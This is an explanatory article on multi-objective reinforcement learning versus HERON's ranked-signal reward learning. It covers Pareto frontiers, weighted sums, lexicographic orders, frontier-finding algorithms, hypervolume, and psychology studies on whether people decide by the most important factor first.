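# Multi-objective reinforcement learning compared with a single reward learned from ranked feedback signals

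## Two ways to train on several feedback signals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. The standard algorithms maximise one number, but practical tasks usually have several measures of success. Engineers at a road junction measure queue length, waiting time and emissions, and a generated program can be judged by how many tests it passes and how many lines it has. One approach, multi-objective reinforcement learning, keeps the measurements separate and, in its best-known form, produces a range of solutions that balance them differently. The other approach builds a single reward from a person's ranking of the measurements by importance. Its main example is HERON, which Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*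 for problems such as traffic lights and code generation.

### Policy, trajectory, return

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a thermostat to introduce most of the terms. The thermostat has to keep a room near 70°F. At every step it reads the temperature (the state) and turns the heater on or off (the action). It earns a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "on below 70°F, off otherwise". Training starts with an essentially random policy, which makes the temperature swing wildly, and over many attempts shifts the policy toward the actions that brought more reward.

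A *trajectory* is a record of a run, or part of one, and contains the temperatures, heater settings and measurements. The *return* is the total reward over a trajectory, usually with later rewards discounted. If three steps earn 1, 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81.

People who write rewards tend to forget that the algorithm maximises the return. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 expert practitioners to write a reward for a small grid world in which a simulated creature must stay fed and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of the 30, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy departed significantly from what they wanted. The experts typically rated how good each single action looked in each situation, while the algorithm added those ratings up over the whole run. If the reward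 for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for being fed, for example, the best policy is to walk to the water and keep drinking.

If the thermostat's owner also has to pay for fuel, there are two things to measure, the time the room spends near 70°F and the fuel burned. Each is a *feedback signal*, a measurement of the system's behaviour with its sign chosen so that higher is better (fuel therefore counts as a negative number). A policy that heats the house all night does well on temperature and badly on fuel. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is the list of signal values at each step, and the return is a list of each signal's total. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls this list-valued reward the crucial difference from the ordinary setting. Unlike two single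 numbers, two lists may have no order, so "the best policy" is not well defined until somebody supplies more information about what they want.

### The usual practice: a weighted sum

Most practitioners supply that information as a *weighted sum*. They multiply each signal by a fixed number and add the results:

reward = w₁ × signal₁ + w₂ × signal₂ + … + wₙ × signalₙ

For traffic lights, the preprint by Bukharin and colleagues gives a weighted sum from earlier traffic studies: −0.5 × queue length − 0.5 × waiting time − 0.5 × delay − 0.25 × emergency stops − light changes + vehicles passing through. The minus signs mark quantities that should be low. The weights set the trade-offs, so one extra light change lowers the reward as much as two extra units of queue length, and one more vehicle passing through makes up for either.

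Practitioners usually set such rates by trial and error rather than deriving them from first principles. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same habit among the researchers behind eight driving publications. By their own account, all had written some version of a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or the signals by hand until the car drove acceptably. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) benchmarks systems in which a language model writes the reward and revises it based on the results. It finds that most of the rewards are still weighted sums and that the later revisions mainly tune the coefficients.

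Setting the weights takes considerable labour, even for a toy problem. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a standard test task in which a simulated craft must land between two flags. Participants could check their weights against an expert's preferences between pairs of recorded landings. Five of them saw only the return that their weights gave each landing, and they changed the weights 50 times on average. The other six also saw a score for overall agreement with the expert, and they averaged 44 changes. Policies trained on the finished rewards touched down on the pad in 20% of trials for the first group and 63% for the second, though these rates are very uncertain because the groups were so small.

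Both families of methods were developed to fix problems with this routine, but each focuses on a different problem. Bukharin and colleagues argue that weights are hard to find. Signals come on different scales and are often correlated, so a designer has to tune several weights at once. Ranking the signals by importance is usually easier than choosing numerical weights, so they use a ranking instead.

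Hayes and colleagues object to fixing the weights before anyone knows what results are possible. Doubling the weight on power may not double a plant's power output, because results need not change in proportion to weights. The engineer who picks the weights is therefore guessing at their effect, and is also settling a trade-off that may be someone else's to make, such as a government deciding how to run a reservoir. A single reward can also produce an acceptable policy when a better one exists. In their example, a first study of a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly, used a single reward and got acceptable behaviour, but a later study tried several ways of combining the two aims and found better policies. Better weights would not answer the objection to timing, so Hayes and colleagues propose finding out what is achievable before anyone commits to a trade-off.

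### Four policies, two signals

Suppose that training could produce only four policies, with these returns on two signals:

| Policy | First signal | Second signal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

D is a poor choice whatever one's priorities, since B is better on both signals. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every signal and better on at least one. B dominates D in this sense, but none of A, B and C dominates another. Moving from A to B gains 4 on the second signal and loses 6 on the first, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much one values each signal.

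The *Pareto frontier* is the set of results from all the policies that no other policy dominates, here the points of A, B and C. *MOCHA* (2026), a paper on multi-objective design, uses "Pareto frontier" only for the results and "Pareto set" for the policies that produce them, whereas Hayes and colleagues use "Pareto front" for the policies.

Choosing one point from the frontier requires a *utility function*, a rule that turns a list of signal values into one number expressing what the decision-maker wants. One example is a weighted sum. Another is the smaller of the two values, which gives A and C a score of 0, D a score of 3 and B a score of 4, and so selects B. No weighted sum selects B, because with positive weights that add up to 1, either A or C always scores at least 5. The frontier is useful to somebody who does not yet know their utility function, because it contains a best choice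 for any function that rises with every signal.

A *lexicographic order* instead compares options on the most important signal first and uses the next signal only to break ties, the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. If the first signal is the most important, A wins with 10, even though it scores zero on the second. C wins if the second signal is the most important, and B loses under both orders.

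Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to whole policies. They find the policies that maximise the first reward, then among these the ones that maximise the second, and so on. Their definition also allows a tolerance. With a tolerance of 6 on the first signal, A and B both remain, since B falls exactly 6 short of the best, and B then wins on the second signal. The size of the tolerance can therefore matter as much as the order of the signals. HERON similarly uses a *margin*, a difference below which two trajectories count as tied on a signal.

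### Learning a reward from comparisons

An order of importance determines which of two results is better but not by how much, and a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a numerical reward. HERON gets one from a technique that researchers first used at scale with human judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and recorded which clip they preferred. The team used these choices to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores behaviour, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to score well. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula.

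The link between choices and scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical assumption from 1952. The chance of preferring one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(first preferred) = sigmoid(R(first) − R(second)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

R is the reward model's total score for a trajectory. Two trajectories with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A trajectory that leads by 1 point has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 3 points has about a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

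Training uses the formula to infer the unknown scores from the known labels, by adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the algorithm computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the trajectory actually preferred. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred trajectory 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below, which produces a stronger correction. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 points to every trajectory would change nothing. A learned score of 7 doesn't correspond to a number of vehicles or degrees, and can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores from the same model.

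HERON keeps the formula and the training step but replaces the human judge with a program that labels each pair by going down the ranked list of signals.

### A menu or a single policy

A multi-objective method that searches for the frontier returns a set of policies, and the user chooses among them after training, when their results are known. In the four-policy example, the user would see (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). HERON returns one policy, based on an order of importance that the user fixed before training. If the first signal ranks highest and only small differences count as ties, that order favours A, and the user may never learn that B was available. Changing priorities also takes more work with HERON, because the user has to write a new order, label the pairs again and retrain instead of switching to another policy in the set.

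Choosing a trade-off after training still requires planning for it in advance. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) calls it a critical limitation of existing frontier-learning methods that they require full multi-objective treatment from the start of training. It proposes building a frontier from policies already trained on single objectives.

The label "multi-objective" can also mislead, because some methods described this way return only one policy. *TREX* (2026) separates single-policy approaches, which mostly reduce the signals to one number through weights or a utility function, from multi-policy approaches, which learn a set of policies. According to Hayes and colleagues, a single-policy algorithm suits a utility function that is fully known in advance and unlikely to change, while a multi-policy algorithm suits one that is unknown or may change. HERON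 suits users between these two cases, who are sure enough of their priorities to rank the signals but not to put numbers on them.

Bukharin and colleagues write that they did not design HERON specifically for multi-objective problems, where improving one objective can harm another and researchers therefore look for the Pareto frontier. They say it applies "if and only if the feedback signals are available and have hierarchal structure", and they have two situations in mind. In the first, the signals have a natural order, as when queue length at a junction clearly matters more than the other signals. In the second, the reward that matters is rare, and less important signals help the model learn. For example, few generated programs pass all their tests, but the type of error still distinguishes a program that nearly works from one that is far from working.

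In HERON, "hierarchical" means that the feedback signals are ranked. In much of the reinforcement learning literature, it describes a policy built from sub-policies, in which a high-level part chooses a subtask and a lower-level part carries it out. HERON does not use sub-policies, so a search for "hierarchical reinforcement learning" will mostly turn up unrelated work.

The "if and only if" is stricter than the rest of the paper, which also reports decent results for HERON on simulated robots whose signals have no clear order. For signals of nearly equal importance, the paper suggests swapping the order at random during labelling. Signals can also be ranked even if they conflict. A and C are as opposed as two policies can be, but an order of importance still determines which one is preferred.

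## Checking whether the signals conflict and can be ranked

Before choosing between a frontier and a ranking, a designer needs to know whether improving one signal makes another much worse, how the decision-maker would trade one against the other, and whether those priorities will last. The designer can answer the first question with a few training runs and the other two mostly by talking with the decision-maker.

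### One policy per signal

To see whether signals conflict, train one policy on each signal alone and then score every policy on every signal. Suppose an engineer does this for throughput and emissions at two junctions (the numbers are invented, and the table gives raw emissions, so lower is better):

| Junction | Policy trained on | Throughput | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Throughput | 100 | 65 |
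| First | Emissions | 80 | 50 |
| Second | Throughput | 100 | 65 |
| Second | Emissions | 98 | 51 |

The signals conflict at the first junction, where cutting emissions by 15 lowers throughput by 20 units. They barely conflict at the second, where the emissions policy lowers throughput by only 2 units, so the engineer could probably deploy it without building a frontier or a ranking.

Bukharin and colleagues made a similar comparison in their traffic experiment. They ranked the number of vehicles passed first, varied which of queue length, waiting time and delay came second, and scored the resulting policies on all four signals. Moving a signal up to second place could greatly improve the score on it.

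The table shows only the extreme policies. A policy with throughput of 97 and emissions of 53 might also exist at the first junction, which would make the choice much easier. Some signals produce absurd policies when trained alone. For example, a controller that only minimises light changes will never change the light, and its terrible throughput doesn't prove that a sensible controller faces a hard trade-off. Training results also vary from run to run, so a gap of 2 may be noise unless it persists when the engineer repeats the training.

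### The exchange question

If the signals conflict, the next step is to ask the decision-maker how much gain on the less important signal would justify losing one unit of the more important one. If throughput is more important, switching to the emissions policy saves 0.75 units of emissions per unit of throughput lost at the first junction (15 ÷ 20) and 7 units at the second (14 ÷ 2). A decision-maker who wants to save at least 2 units of emissions per unit of throughput lost should therefore keep the throughput policy at the first junction and switch at the second. The agreed figure of 2 is a weight, and if that weight holds at all levels of traffic, the reward can be 2 × throughput − emissions.

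If the answer is "no amount", the signals have a strict ranking. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, point out that such a ranking violates the Archimedean axiom, the assumption that enough of the lesser goods can always make up for a loss of the greater. Under this ranking, the throughput policy wins at both junctions. At the second, the city accepts 14 extra units of emissions for 2 units of throughput, unless a margin makes the two policies count as tied.

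People who answer "no amount" sometimes have a minimum in mind. They may insist on throughput of at least 90 and care mainly about emissions beyond that. A strict ranking would keep pushing throughput toward 100 whatever the emissions, so they want a constraint instead. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) explains that any policy that breaks a constraint ranks below every policy that meets them all, but constraints don't affect the ranking among policies that meet them.

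If the decision-makers disagree or answer "it depends", neither a weight nor a ranking represents what they want, which is a reason to compute a Pareto frontier instead.

### When a set of policies is worth having

Some researchers think a single reward is always enough. The best-known statement of this view is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of one reward. Roijers and colleagues reply that converting several objectives into one reward takes two steps. Somebody has to specify a function that turns the list of values into one number, and then construct a reward whose sum equals that number. They describe three situations in which one of these steps can fail, using the example of a public transport system that aims to reduce both travel time and pollution.

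In the *unknown weights* situation, the weights become known only after training. For instance, the transport operator has to buy pollution credits, whose price changes constantly. Replanning a complex network every day may be infeasible, so the operator computes a set of policies in advance that includes a best one for every possible price, then each day selects the best one for the current price. This takes more computation than finding a single policy, but the operator does it only once.

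In the *decision support* situation, nobody can state the weights even when it is time to choose. A new train line might save time but block a beautiful view, and members of a committee might value the view differently. An economist could estimate its value from house prices, but Roijers and colleagues object that choosing weights requires people to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. They would rather show the committee the set of policies and let it choose one.

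In the *known weights* situation, one policy is enough, but ordinary algorithms may not find it if the utility function is not a weighted sum. Suppose the utility is the smaller of two totals, and two steps bring rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The totals are (1, 1), so the utility is 1. An algorithm that takes the smaller reward at each step and adds the results gets 0, so it optimizes the wrong objective. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) also calls this situation the "known utility function scenario", which is a broader name. A firm ranking belongs here too, since it already determines which policy is best.

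Even if a decision-maker's priorities are clear today, the designer should also ask whether they are likely to change after training. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where plans run for more than a decade and each new government brings its own priorities. With a set of policies ready, the new government can switch at once, whereas a single policy would behave poorly for a while as it adapted. Cancelling orders and retraining staff would still cost money.

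Hayes and colleagues also describe a city that trains its traffic controller using one signal for all pollution, then finds from a map of the results that levels are high around a school. The city should split the signal in two, one for overall pollution and one for sensitive places. The old frontier is then of limited use, because nobody considered the school when training its policies. A frontier lets a city change its priorities among known signals without retraining, but adding a new signal usually requires more training under either approach.

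### When the task supplies the order

The exchange question is easy to answer in HERON's second use case, where the main reward is rare and the lesser signals only guide learning. For example, no user would give up a working program for a better kind of error. Bukharin and colleagues always rank the rare reward first here.

The score table is less useful when one reward is rare, because a policy trained on that reward alone may almost never earn it and so learn very little. Its poor results would then reflect a lack of feedback rather than a conflict between signals.

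However, the task determines only which signal ranks first. If there are several lesser signals, someone still has to rank them. And if users value one of them, such as the speed of a program, for its own sake, it is a second goal, and the question of how much of one goal to trade for the other still applies.

### Do people decide by the most important factor first?

If the task does not determine how the signals rank, a person has to rank them. Bukharin and colleagues argue that this comes naturally because people typically consider factors one at a time, in order of importance. They cite no evidence for this, but psychologists have tested the idea at length.

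The best-known version is Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *take-the-best* rule, which they illustrate with the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. A person who recognises only one of the cities picks that one. A person who recognises both considers what they know in order of reliability, such as whether each city has a major-league soccer team, and decides by the first fact that separates the two. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge answering all 3,403 pairings of 83 cities, using nine such facts. Accuracy peaked at around 77%, and the rule matched or beat every competitor, including multiple regression. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that people follow the rule. City size also has a right answer, whereas a trade-off between throughput and emissions depends on what somebody wants.

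Experiments give mixed evidence that people use take-the-best. *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (Newell and Shanks, 2003) describes work by Arndt Bröder in which participants predicted which of two companies' shares would be more profitable and could buy up to four facts to help them. When facts were expensive, 65% of participants made choices that fitted take-the-best, compared with only about 15% when facts were cheap or free. The design favoured the rule, since Bröder told participants how reliable each fact was and made them buy the most reliable first. Newell and Shanks let participants buy facts in any order. Their participants also used take-the-best more when information cost more, but many kept buying after finding a fact that distinguished the companies.

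In their review of this work, *Challenging some common beliefs*, Bröder and Newell (2008) report that people use take-the-best more when its expected payoff is higher relative to that of a weighted sum. Across 11 experimental conditions, the correlation between this relative payoff and the share of participants using take-the-best was 0.83. In one experiment, 38% of participants kept paying for a useless fact. Bröder and Newell suggest that stopping at the first decisive fact, as take-the-best does, may be the exception. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* is more favourable to take-the-best, reporting strong experimental support for it in many people's decisions from memory.

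These results suggest that people often ignore lesser factors to save money or effort, rather than because the factors don't matter to them. That weakens the analogy with HERON. A program that labels trajectories can read every signal with almost no computation, so there is no such reason for it to stop at the first.

The strongest evidence for HERON's claim comes from a study of preferences. Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, ran two experiments with 1,964 and 1,798 US adults. Each participant made 90 choices, 30 each between immigrants to admit, Senate primary candidates and climate policies. A statistical model then identified the strategy that best fitted each person's choices on each topic. In the first experiment, take-the-best came out ahead:

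| | Options differ on every attribute | Options tie on some attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit: take-the-best | 53.7% | 44.6% |
| Best fit: weighted sum | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Best fit changed between topics | 66.6% | 76.2% |

The last row matters most to a designer. Most people changed strategy from one political topic to another, so someone who ranks signals strictly at a junction may well trade them off in a different task.

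A good fit also does not prove that people reason this way. With three yes-or-no attributes weighted 4, 2 and 1, the first outweighs the other two together, so a weighted sum produces the same choices as take-the-best. Banavar and Bansak acknowledge this problem, but point out that the people their model assigned to take-the-best also answered faster than those it assigned to the weighted sum, as expected if they looked at fewer attributes.

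A bigger problem for reward design is that every attribute in the study had only two levels. Queue length and emissions vary by degree, so at a junction a tiny loss on the most important signal can bring a huge gain on another. These trade-offs are the hardest test of a strict ranking, and a study with two-level attributes can include few of them.

Take-the-best did worse in *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies*, where a weighted sum predicted 80% of choices and take-the-best 71%. The two rules disagreed on only 39% of trials, and on those the weighted sum predicted 60% of choices. Information was free in that experiment and the task rewarded weighing it, which put take-the-best at a disadvantage.

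Many people choose as if one factor decides, but "typically" is too strong. Bukharin and colleagues also argue that ranking signals is easier than putting numbers on them, which could be true even if people rarely choose based on one factor.

### Testing a stated ranking

People do not always describe their own priorities accurately. Banavar and Bansak asked participants how much weight they gave each attribute. The model inferred from participants' choices that they used some attributes heavily and ignored others, but their answers did not show such a sharp split. A designer should therefore test a ranking on concrete cases before training on it.

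"Safety first" is a good rule to test this way. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that is about to smash a vase. Swerving would save the vase but raise the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. If the dog's safety strictly comes first, the robot should break the vase. Over 1,000 such encounters, it would destroy 1,000 vases to prevent about five collisions with the dog. They suggest that an owner might well accept the extra risk, especially if a collision would only inconvenience the dog. An owner who says "safety first" but still wants the robot to swerve is trading safety against property, so a strict ranking would train the wrong behaviour.

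The engineer at the junction can run the same test with the score table by offering the decision-maker a small loss on the top signal for a large gain on the other, such as throughput of 98 instead of 100 with emissions of 51 instead of 65. A refusal is strong evidence for the ranking. If the decision-maker accepts, the engineer increases the loss step by step until they refuse, then repeats the test with a larger cut in emissions. If the largest loss the decision-maker accepts stays the same, they probably want a ranking with a margin, or a minimum level of throughput. If it grows with the cut in emissions, they are making a trade-off and need weights or a frontier.

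## Training a set of policies that covers the trade-offs

When a decision-maker cannot commit to weights or an order in advance, the designer trains several policies and lets someone choose among them afterwards. The work has five steps:

1. Record the reward at every step as a list of signal values, without adding them up.
2. Train policies for different trade-offs between the signals.
3. Run each trained policy again, average its returns on every signal, and discard the policies that another one dominates.
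4. Measure how well the remaining policies cover the range of trade-offs, and train more where there are gaps.
5. Show the results to the decision-maker, or apply a utility function once somebody knows it.

Step 3 uses fresh runs even though many algorithms already estimate each policy's returns. Hayes and colleagues warn against relying on those estimates, which can be noisy or biased. An error can lead the decision-maker to pass over the best policy or pick one that performs worse than estimated. For step 5, a list of results is enough if the set of policies is small. If it is large, the designer can ask the decision-maker to compare pairs of results and fit a model of the utility function to the answers.

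Step 2 is the hard part. The right algorithm depends on two earlier decisions: whether a policy may act at random, and whether the decision-maker cares about the average of many runs or about each run separately.

### What weighted sums leave out

Training once for each of many weight settings can produce different trade-offs, but it can miss some policies however many weights are tried. In the four-policy example, no weighted sum selects B (4, 4), because A (10, 0) or C (0, 10) always scores higher.

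On a graph with one signal on each axis, B lies in a dent in the frontier, below the straight line from A to C. A weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge, so it never selects B. If B were (6, 6), it would lie above the line and equal weights would select it. A *convex coverage set* is a set of policies that includes a best one for every weighted sum. Here that set contains only A and C.

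Missing B does no harm if the utility function is a weighted sum. Hayes and colleagues give the example of goods that a user buys and sells on an open market, where prices supply the weights. But a user who wants a reasonable result on both signals needs B, because the set otherwise offers only two extremes.

### Average results and single runs

If a controller flips a fair coin before each run and follows A on heads and C on tails, its average result is (5, 5), which is better than B on both signals. More generally, when policies may randomize and only average results matter, mixtures of the policies in the convex coverage set are enough to build the whole frontier. That set is usually much smaller than the frontier and easier to compute.

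However, no single run of the coin-flip policy is balanced. Every run ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10). For a decision-maker whose utility is the smaller of the two values, the comparison with B depends on when the utility function is applied (assuming that B returns (4, 4) on every run):

| Policy | Average result | Utility of the average | Average utility of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
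| Coin flip between A and C | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The literature calls the first measure *scalarised expected returns* and the second *expected scalarised returns*. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, an early arrival makes up for a late one, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey matters separately. The two measures always agree when the utility function is a weighted sum, so the choice between them matters only for other utility functions.

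Random policies can also be unacceptable regardless of their average results. Patients would object to a doctor who chose their medicine at random, and nobody would accept a dam controller with a small chance of emptying the reservoir onto a town.

A policy with a memory can sometimes balance objectives without randomness. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond et al., 2025) describes a delivery task in which the learner, at each step, either collects a package for a reward of (3, 0) or delivers one for (0, 3). A deterministic policy that sees only the current situation must repeat one action forever. With a discount of 0.9 per step, it earns (30, 0) or (0, 30). A policy that remembers its last action can alternate and earn about (15.8, 14.2) on every run. For this reason, algorithms that go beyond weighted sums often add the rewards earned so far to the policy's input.

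### Repeated training with different weights

The simplest algorithms train one policy per weight setting, using ordinary single-reward methods. Mossalam and co-authors brought this approach to deep learning in 2016. As Hayes and colleagues describe it, each policy has its own neural network, which estimates the return on every signal for every action. To save time, training for a new weight setting starts from the network trained for a similar one.

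A designer can also reduce the number of training runs by choosing the weights carefully. Suppose training on each signal alone has produced A and C. If w is the weight on the first signal and 1 − w the weight on the second, their scores are 10w and 10(1 − w). Both policies score 5 at w = 0.5. This is the *corner weight*, the point at which the current set is weakest and a new policy could improve it most, so the next run uses it. If that run finds a policy such as (6, 6), there are two new corner weights to try. If it finds nothing better than 5, no other weight can yield an improvement either, and the search is complete. In the example, the search would stop there without finding B, because B does not beat both A and C at any weight.

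Evenly spread weights may not produce evenly spread results. Hayes and colleagues trained a dam controller 30 times, each with randomly drawn weights, to balance flood risk against unmet demand for water. Most of the 30 policies scored nearly the same, around −1.0 for flooding and −10.7 for water demand. They then used a related method that rewards a group of policies for being undominated and far apart, and a single training run produced a much more even spread.

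*PA2D-MORL* (Hu and Luo, 2024) chooses the weights based on the current policy. For each signal, the algorithm computes how to change the policy's parameters to improve that signal. It then looks for weights that combine these changes into one that improves all the signals. If no such combination exists, the policy may already be on the frontier. Later in training, the algorithm finds the widest gaps between neighbouring results and trains the policies on either side of them. Hu and Luo report better frontiers than the previous leading method on seven simulated robot tasks.

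### Learning many trade-offs at once

Repeated runs waste effort when different trade-offs require similar skills. Several algorithms therefore learn many trade-offs in a single training run.

*Pareto Q-learning*, which Van Moffaert and Nowé published in 2014, extends Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation. That number estimates the return if the learner takes the action and acts well afterwards. Pareto Q-learning instead keeps a set of lists in each cell. If one action can lead to (10, 0), (4, 4) or (3, 3), depending on what the learner does next, the cell keeps (10, 0) and (4, 4) and drops (3, 3), which (4, 4) dominates. Because the algorithm removes only dominated results, it can keep a policy like B. But it needs a table of situations, which rules out tasks with camera images or continuous measurements. Hayes and colleagues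 mention only an initial attempt to combine it with deep learning.

*Envelope Q-learning*, from *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019), scales further. It trains one neural network that takes both the situation and a weight for each objective as input. For each action, the network predicts a return for each objective, and the learner picks the action with the highest weighted sum. After training, a user can change the weights and immediately get a different behaviour.

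The method's main innovation is how it updates its predictions. Suppose the network is learning for weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and its best prediction for the next situation under those weights is (3, 3), which scores 3. Under other weights, it has already learned that (6, 5) is possible from the same situation. An ordinary update would use (3, 3). The envelope update also searches the predictions for other weights and uses (6, 5), because it scores 5.8 under the current weights. The training target is then the reward just received plus the discounted list (6, 5). What the network learns under one set of weights can therefore improve the policy for all the others.

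Early in training, the network learns to match the whole list of returns. Yang and colleagues found this hard to optimise directly, so they gradually shift the emphasis to matching the weighted score. In the video game Super Mario Bros., with randomly chosen weights, their method roughly doubled the baseline's average utility.

One network may struggle to represent very different behaviours. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PSL-MORL, in which a second network generates the parameters of a separate policy network for each set of weights. Such generators are unstable to train, so the method blends their output with a shared set of parameters. PSL-MORL covered the frontier better than earlier methods on a navigation task and several simulated robots, but it still trains every policy on a weighted sum.

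In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026) combined a weight-conditioned network with the search for corner weights. They trained a simulated truck to change lanes and adjust its speed on a motorway, using safety, energy cost and driver cost as the three signals. One training run of a million steps produced a policy that they could evaluate at 500 weight settings. At every traffic level, the cheapest policy that reliably reached its destination cost about 0.0012 euros per metre. A calculation for a truck driving at its ideal constant speed gives the same figure, an independent check that few real tasks offer.

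### Searching with constraints

To find policies like B, an algorithm has to look for something other than the highest weighted sum. IPRO, the method of Röpke and colleagues, repeatedly searches for a policy that beats a chosen reference point on every signal. In the four-policy example it works as follows:

1. Training on each signal alone produces A and C. All remaining frontier points must lie in the square between (0, 0) and (10, 10).
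2. The first reference point is (0, 0). The algorithm scores each policy by its smaller lead over this point, which is 4 for B, 3 for D and 0 for A and C, so it finds B. (A small extra term breaks ties in favour of undominated policies.)
3. Anything worse than B on both signals is now irrelevant, and anything better on both is impossible, since the search would have found it. Two rectangles remain, with lower corners at (4, 0) and (0, 4).
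4. No policy beats (4, 0) on both signals, and none beats (0, 4). The algorithm closes both rectangles, and the frontier is complete.

At every stage, the unexplored rectangles show how far away any missing policy could be. IPRO stops when every point on the frontier must be within a user-set tolerance of a known result. This guarantee assumes that each search succeeds whenever a suitable policy exists, which reinforcement learning cannot ensure. If a later result contradicts an earlier failed search, IPRO goes back and corrects its record of the explored regions.

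Röpke and colleagues compared IPRO with three other methods. GPI-LS and envelope Q-learning both rely on weighted sums. Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) train one network to aim for a requested list of returns and are designed for tasks without randomness. The table shows the largest distance from any frontier point to the nearest result that each method found, so 0 means a complete frontier:

| Benchmark | Signals | IPRO, best version | PCN | GPI-LS | Envelope Q-learning |
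|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 28.6 |
| Minecart | 3 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| MO-Reacher | 4 | 2.84 | 18.95 | 8.5 | 11.41 |

In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the fuel needed to reach it. Some of the best compromises lie in dents in the frontier, as B does, so the two weighted-sum methods cannot find them all. Minecart's frontier has no dents by design, and the same two methods outperformed the others there. The shape of the frontier therefore matters more than the general quality of the algorithm, and a designer rarely knows that shape in advance.

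The table favors IPRO because it gives the best of three versions built on different learning algorithms. The worst version scored 15.02 on MO-Reacher, lower than both weighted-sum methods. IPRO also tends to need more training data because it learns one policy at a time.

C-MORL uses constraints differently, to fill gaps in the frontier. In *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) first train a few policies with fixed weights. They then select the ones in the emptiest parts of the frontier and improve one signal at a time, while requiring the others to keep most of their value. For example, starting from a policy with returns of (100, 50), the algorithm might raise the first signal while keeping the second at 45 or more. It repeats this from several starting points and in several directions. In one test with a fixed training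 budget, six starting policies gave a slightly better frontier than eleven, because each received more training.

C-MORL achieved the largest hypervolume, a common measure of coverage, on all ten of its benchmarks. Some of the wins were substantial, such as 2.29 against 1.94 for the best competitor on a three-signal hopping robot. Others were too small to mean much, such as 3.13 ± 0.20 against 3.10 ± 0.25 on a two-signal walking robot. On the most demanding benchmark, a building's heating system with nine signals, three of the five competing methods had not finished after 100 hours, and C-MORL scored 7.93 against 7.28 for the better of the other two.

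### Measuring coverage

*Hypervolume* is the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, measured from a reference point that is worse than all of them. With two signals it is an area. Take (−1, −1) as the reference point for A, B and C:

- Between −1 and 0 on the first signal, C reaches highest on the second, from −1 to 10. The area is 1 × 11 = 11.
- Between 0 and 4, B reaches highest, from −1 to 4. The area is 4 × 5 = 20.
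- Between 4 and 10, only A is left, from −1 to 0. The area is 6 × 1 = 6.

The total area is 37. Without B, it is 11 + 10 × 1 = 21, so removing the balanced policy reduces the area by 16, or 43%. Adding D would not change the area, because B already dominates every point that D dominates.

The percentage depends heavily on the reference point. From (−10, −10), removing B lowers the hypervolume from 316 to 300, a loss of only 5%. From (0, 0), B accounts for the entire area of 16, so a set without A and C would get the same score as the full frontier. This could happen in practice, because *MOCHA* measures from zero and Röpke and colleagues measure from the frontier's worst value on each signal, which in this example is also (0, 0). Hypervolumes can be compared only if they use the same reference point and units.

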